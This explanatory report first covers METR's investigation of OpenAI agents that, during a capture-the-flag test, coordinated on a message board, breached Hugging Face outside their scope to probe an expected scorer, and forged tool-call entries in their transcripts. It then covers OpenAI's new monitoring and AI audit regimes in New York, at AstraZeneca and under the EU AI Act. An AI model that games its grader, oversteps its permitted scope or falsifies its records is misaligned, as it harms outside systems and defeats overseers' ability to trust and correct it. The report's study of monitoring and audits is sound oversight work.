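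METR instead thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they already had the answers days before the attack. But their traces showed that they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. So they looked for a way to make a cheat appear legitimate, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about the scorer.

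METR had its AI analysts examine the traces of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, and list every reason each agent gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
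| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave several reasons, so the counts alone do not show what mainly motivated them. When the analysts picked one main motive for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt might contain an answer or show how the scorer had treated that attempt. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and agents that joined at other times may have had different reasons.

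METR's explanation is still more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going. This part of the argument relies on what the agents did as well as what they wrote, which matters because a reasoning trace can omit what influenced a decision.

The remedy also depends on the agents' motive. Keeping solutions off the internet would help if the agents wanted answers, but if they were trying to satisfy a scorer, it might help more to fix the impossible tasks and tell agents how the scoring works. OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by just submitting their flags. Their mistaken belief that transcripts were checked would have been very hard to discover from a log that recorded actions without reasons.

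Both reports attribute some of the behaviour to impossible tasks, and OpenAI has evidence for this that does not depend on the traces. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Whether they shared a purpose

The messages clearly show that the agents divided up work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give other agents useful information.

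In many traces, the agents also mention helping "peers" or "the collective". This could mean that the agents had a common aim, or that hundreds of copies of nearly the same model read the same messages and drew the same conclusion. Only 21 of the 100 agents in METR's table gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate in other settings might explain the behaviour, but this question was outside the scope of METR's investigation. METR adds that its AI analysts may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

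The evidence that agents recognised the limits of their task is stronger. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. METR searched all 1,300 or so transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

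These traces were obvious enough that a monitor would only have needed to read them during the attack, without inferring a hidden motive.

### Transcripts that the agents falsified

The agents looked for ways to alter their own records to deceive a scorer they believed existed. METR found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries for tool calls, showing a command or result that differed from what had actually happened. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

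All the tampering attempts METR found were small, obvious experiments. Several agents tried to rewrite an earlier entry, but METR found no transcript in which one succeeded. More skilful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript, but METR would then have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill too.

OpenAI's report appears to contradict this, stating that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from the one METR received, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts. Neither report resolves this, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

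A separate recorder outside the agents' reach could have detected the false entries by logging which command actually ran. A hash chain would not have detected them.

The message board had a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed. It considers major changes unlikely but could not rule them out, because it had no transcripts from after 13 July.

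METR's investigators also saw only one transcript from before 7 July. OpenAI's rebuild of the server had removed the earlier messages from the running system. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover such causes and says this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could remove confidential information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from raw reasoning traces, so METR paraphrased the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

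### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of reasoning traces and actions to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. The monitors look for signs such as deception, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

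The new rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor, because it makes doubt a reason to stop a test. On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible given how explicit the traces were, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it developed the monitor, and its report gives no false-positive rate.

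OpenAI also tested a conscience filter on records of the incident. The filter is a mode in its coding product in which another model reviews certain risky commands before they run, and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the filter would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. The filter existed in July, but the agents being tested ran without it.

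In other preliminary experiments, models compromised out-of-bounds systems less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products. OpenAI has also introduced a test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope, and reports a violation rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI measured the 0% rate itself, on a kind of failure it had just been trying to eliminate. The rate does not hold in every setting, because Astra overstepped its limits in some of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises.

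## Audits in companies and in law

METR investigated OpenAI's agents after an attack, but some companies and legislators have set up reviews that don't require an incident. The drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside firm to check its use of AI against its own ethical principles. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited every year. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require high-risk systems to keep logs.

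### AstraZeneca's audit of its own principles

In November 2020, AstraZeneca's board published five principles for data and AI. Systems should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and both human-centric and socially beneficial. About a year later, the company hired a professional services firm to assess how far its staff had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the process for 12 months, attending meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, as the paper discloses.

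One part of the audit examined whether the company had sound processes for managing AI, and the other examined selected projects in depth. The auditors interviewed managers and developers and read samples of their documentation. They did not review source code or datasets, or test what any model did. Because they assessed only how people built and managed the systems, they did not use an ethical audit trail.

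The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, or three to four people working full time. About four full-time staff had also worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021. Mökander and Floridi call the audit relatively light-touch, and testing individual models would presumably have taken more work.

### Turning a principle into something to check

AstraZeneca broke each principle down into more concrete commitments, but an auditor still had to turn those into questions. The questions in this table are invented:

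| Principle | Commitment | A question an auditor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Use robust, inclusive datasets | How many of the patients in the training data were over 75? |
| Explainable and transparent | Document algorithms appropriately | Does the description match the version now in use? |
| Accountable | Match governance to the system's risk | Who rated this system low-risk, and why? |

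A precise question about patients over 75 still leaves open how many would be enough. AstraZeneca's auditors avoided yes-or-no checklists and asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair. One auditor said the most useful information came from listening to the answers and following them up. This approach is good for discovering problems, but two auditors could reach different conclusions, and an outsider could not check either conclusion by repeating a calculation.

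AstraZeneca also struggled to decide which systems the principles covered. One manager insisted that the team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company responded with a list of examples instead of a definition. The principles did not cover an ordinary statistical test during data analysis, but they did cover an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial.

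The examples helped staff, but they did not produce a complete inventory of the company's AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify and select projects for the in-depth reviews. A department could have put forward its best-run project.

Systems bought from other companies were even harder to check. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee replied that the supplier had not provided access to it. Mökander and Floridi warn that if purchased systems face weaker requirements, a company may outsource its most sensitive projects.

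Most of the study's findings concern the organisation. Research staff tended to think of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. The principles took more than six months to write and another year to introduce, yet some parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document when the audit took place. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, which is a real benefit, but the study did not measure whether any AI system behaved better afterwards.

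### The calculation in New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a much narrower audit with a numerical result. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

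The auditor first calculates the share of applicants from each group whom the tool selects. Dividing this by the share for the most-selected group gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give this example:

| Group | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
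| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |

American agencies that enforce discrimination law use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example just reaches 0.8. If one fewer woman had advanced, it would have been 0.78.

The city's law sets no minimum, however. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit's results, although employers must obey other anti-discrimination laws. The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability.

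When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This method can miss bias among the highest scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women. The ratio for women is then 0.33, but the audit would still report 1.

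Missing data can also change the result. In the first example, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the selection rate for women would lie between two limits:

40 / 150 ≤ rate ≤ 90 / 150

The lower limit applies if none of the 50 advanced and the upper limit if all of them did. Dividing these limits by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

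DCWP does not let auditors use software to guess an applicant's sex or race when that information is missing. When an employer has too little historical data, an auditor may use data pooled from several employers or test data, and DCWP sets no requirements for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used applicant scores from a random number generator, which may satisfy the law but does not measure how the tool treats real people.

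### Why a missing report was not proof of a violation

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice.

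The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The share of employers breaking the law may therefore be lower than about 95%. If two employers use identical software, but one treats the score as the most important factor and the other treats it as one of five equal factors, only the first needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and applicants cannot see how it decided.

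The paper lists seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice, and only some would be violations:

| Explanation | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
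| It had an audit done but withheld the results | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the law requires a clear and conspicuous place |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that visibly complied but not those that broke the law, because nobody knew how many employers the law covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

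Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. A low impact ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and the damages could be much larger than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results.

This makes the published results hard to interpret. *Null Compliance* found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their larger collection of 116 audits. The first figure counts individual ratios and the second counts audits, each of which contains many ratios. Neither shows how much bias the unpublished audits found.

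Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency for a public register. This would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching and stop employers from quietly replacing an old audit. But a missing entry would be meaningful only if employers also had to declare when they use a tool they consider exempt.

### The review of New York's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that auditors made to its 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

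DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though nobody had fully investigated them. The comparison covers only companies that had published an audit.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP saw no evidence of widespread violations and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because an agency that receives few complaints and rarely looks for violations will find few of them, however common they are. Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

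DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and use more technical expertise in its reviews. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. An employer that publishes nothing will therefore probably remain hard to detect unless an applicant complains.

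### What the EU AI Act requires operators to log

The EU AI Act regulates the record itself. Its logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, education, credit assessment and border control. The law divides the work between providers, which develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, which use it:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
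| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 defines the events by their purpose. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result.

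None of this requires recording a moral reason. Suppose recruitment software ranks a 58-year-old applicant 212th out of 300. A log could record the time, the software version, her file number and her rank. Article 12 does not require it to record whether the software took her age into account or whether anyone considered that fair. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it does not require the explanation to be logged.

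An auditor could still conduct an ethical review from events alone, for example by comparing how the software ranked older and younger applicants. The auditor would need the applicants' ages, and collecting data on some other characteristics, such as ethnicity, is legally sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a recent amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases.

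Six months may be too short for such a review. An applicant might learn a year later that the company hired nobody over 50. By then, the company may have deleted the relevant logs, unless another law required it to keep them. Article 12 also does not require the log to be tamper-evident.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Some older systems also get a grace period.

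The law firm Cobalt attributes the delay to unfinished harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply. AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026* lists ISO/IEC DIS 24970, a draft international standard on AI logging, among the unfinished standards. AgenticRail, which sells compliance technology, also claims that Article 12 requires evidence of checks made before each action, but Article 12 contains no such requirement. Until the standards are ready, companies will have little official guidance for judging such claims.

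### Who pays the auditor and what the auditor can see

AstraZeneca chose and paid its auditor, as employers or software vendors usually do in New York. DCWP does not count auditors as independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But it has no list of approved auditors, and an ordinary audit fee evidently does not disqualify anyone. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year therefore has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave "passed" verdicts even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit in which it gave a "failed" verdict.

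This does not prove that the auditor was biased, because its clients may have withheld the failures. A public body could rule out both explanations by assigning the auditor and publishing the result. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested part of this idea with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI audit could copy these arrangements, but it is much harder to repeat a measurement of fairness than one of chimney smoke.

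Even an honest auditor needs access to the tool being audited. New York's law places its duties on employers, partly because the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors usually have no direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

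An employer can solve part of this problem by requiring access for auditors in the contract when it buys a tool. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to existing purchasing procedures. A company as large as AstraZeneca could probably insist on such terms, but a small employer may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that legislation is often vague about what it means to "audit" an AI system. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), which drew on interviews with 34 people in the field across seven countries, found that ethics audits tend to lack measures of success, reports to outsiders and strong involvement of the people affected. New York's law does provide a measure and a public report, but only by reducing bias to a ratio. AstraZeneca's audit covered far more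 of what people mean by ethics, but it was meant for the company's own decision-makers.

### Human reviewers who defer to the system

Many filters and laws rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, but people often accept a wrong suggestion because a computer made it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

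| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | about 80% | about 20% |
| Moderately experienced | about 81% | about 25% |
| Very experienced | about 82% | about 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment used medical images, so it does not show how often a reviewer would defer on a moral question. Deference could be worse there, because a reviewer who disagrees with the system may have no later test result to prove them right.

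New York's law is especially vulnerable to this problem. An employer may tell its recruiters to treat a tool's score as one factor among five and conclude that the tool needs no audit. If the recruiters follow the score in nearly every case, the tool effectively makes the decision, even though the written procedure puts it outside the law's scope. An investigator would have to compare the scores with the recruiters' decisions to detect this.

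The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check may add less protection than it seems to, because both people see the same suggestion and a convincing false match is likely to mislead them both.

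Operators can take other precautions. At the clinic whose assistant sends patients' records, the records officer could decide whether an email is acceptable before seeing the filter's verdict. This takes longer, but it prevents the verdict from influencing the officer's first judgement. The clinic could also include test emails with deliberately wrong verdicts among those the officer reviews, without sending them, and count how many of these verdicts the officer corrects.

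A log can help here even if it contains only events. If it shows that the officer approved 500 emails in a row and spent four seconds on each, the clinic has good reason to doubt that anyone read the attachments. The cause may be deference or the workload from false alarms, so the clinic would have to check how many false alarms were in the queue before blaming the officer.

### Independent audits of AI developers

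Companies that build the most capable models are also beginning to face outside review. Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the trouble METR had getting complete records from OpenAI after the attack. Because they would already work inside the company, they could request missing transcripts immediately and examine a model before its release.

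The independence of embedded evaluators would depend on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes. The scope of their work matters just as much. If it excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, as METR's did at OpenAI, evaluators could read every reasoning trace and still have no mandate to assess whether staff responded properly to the alarms.
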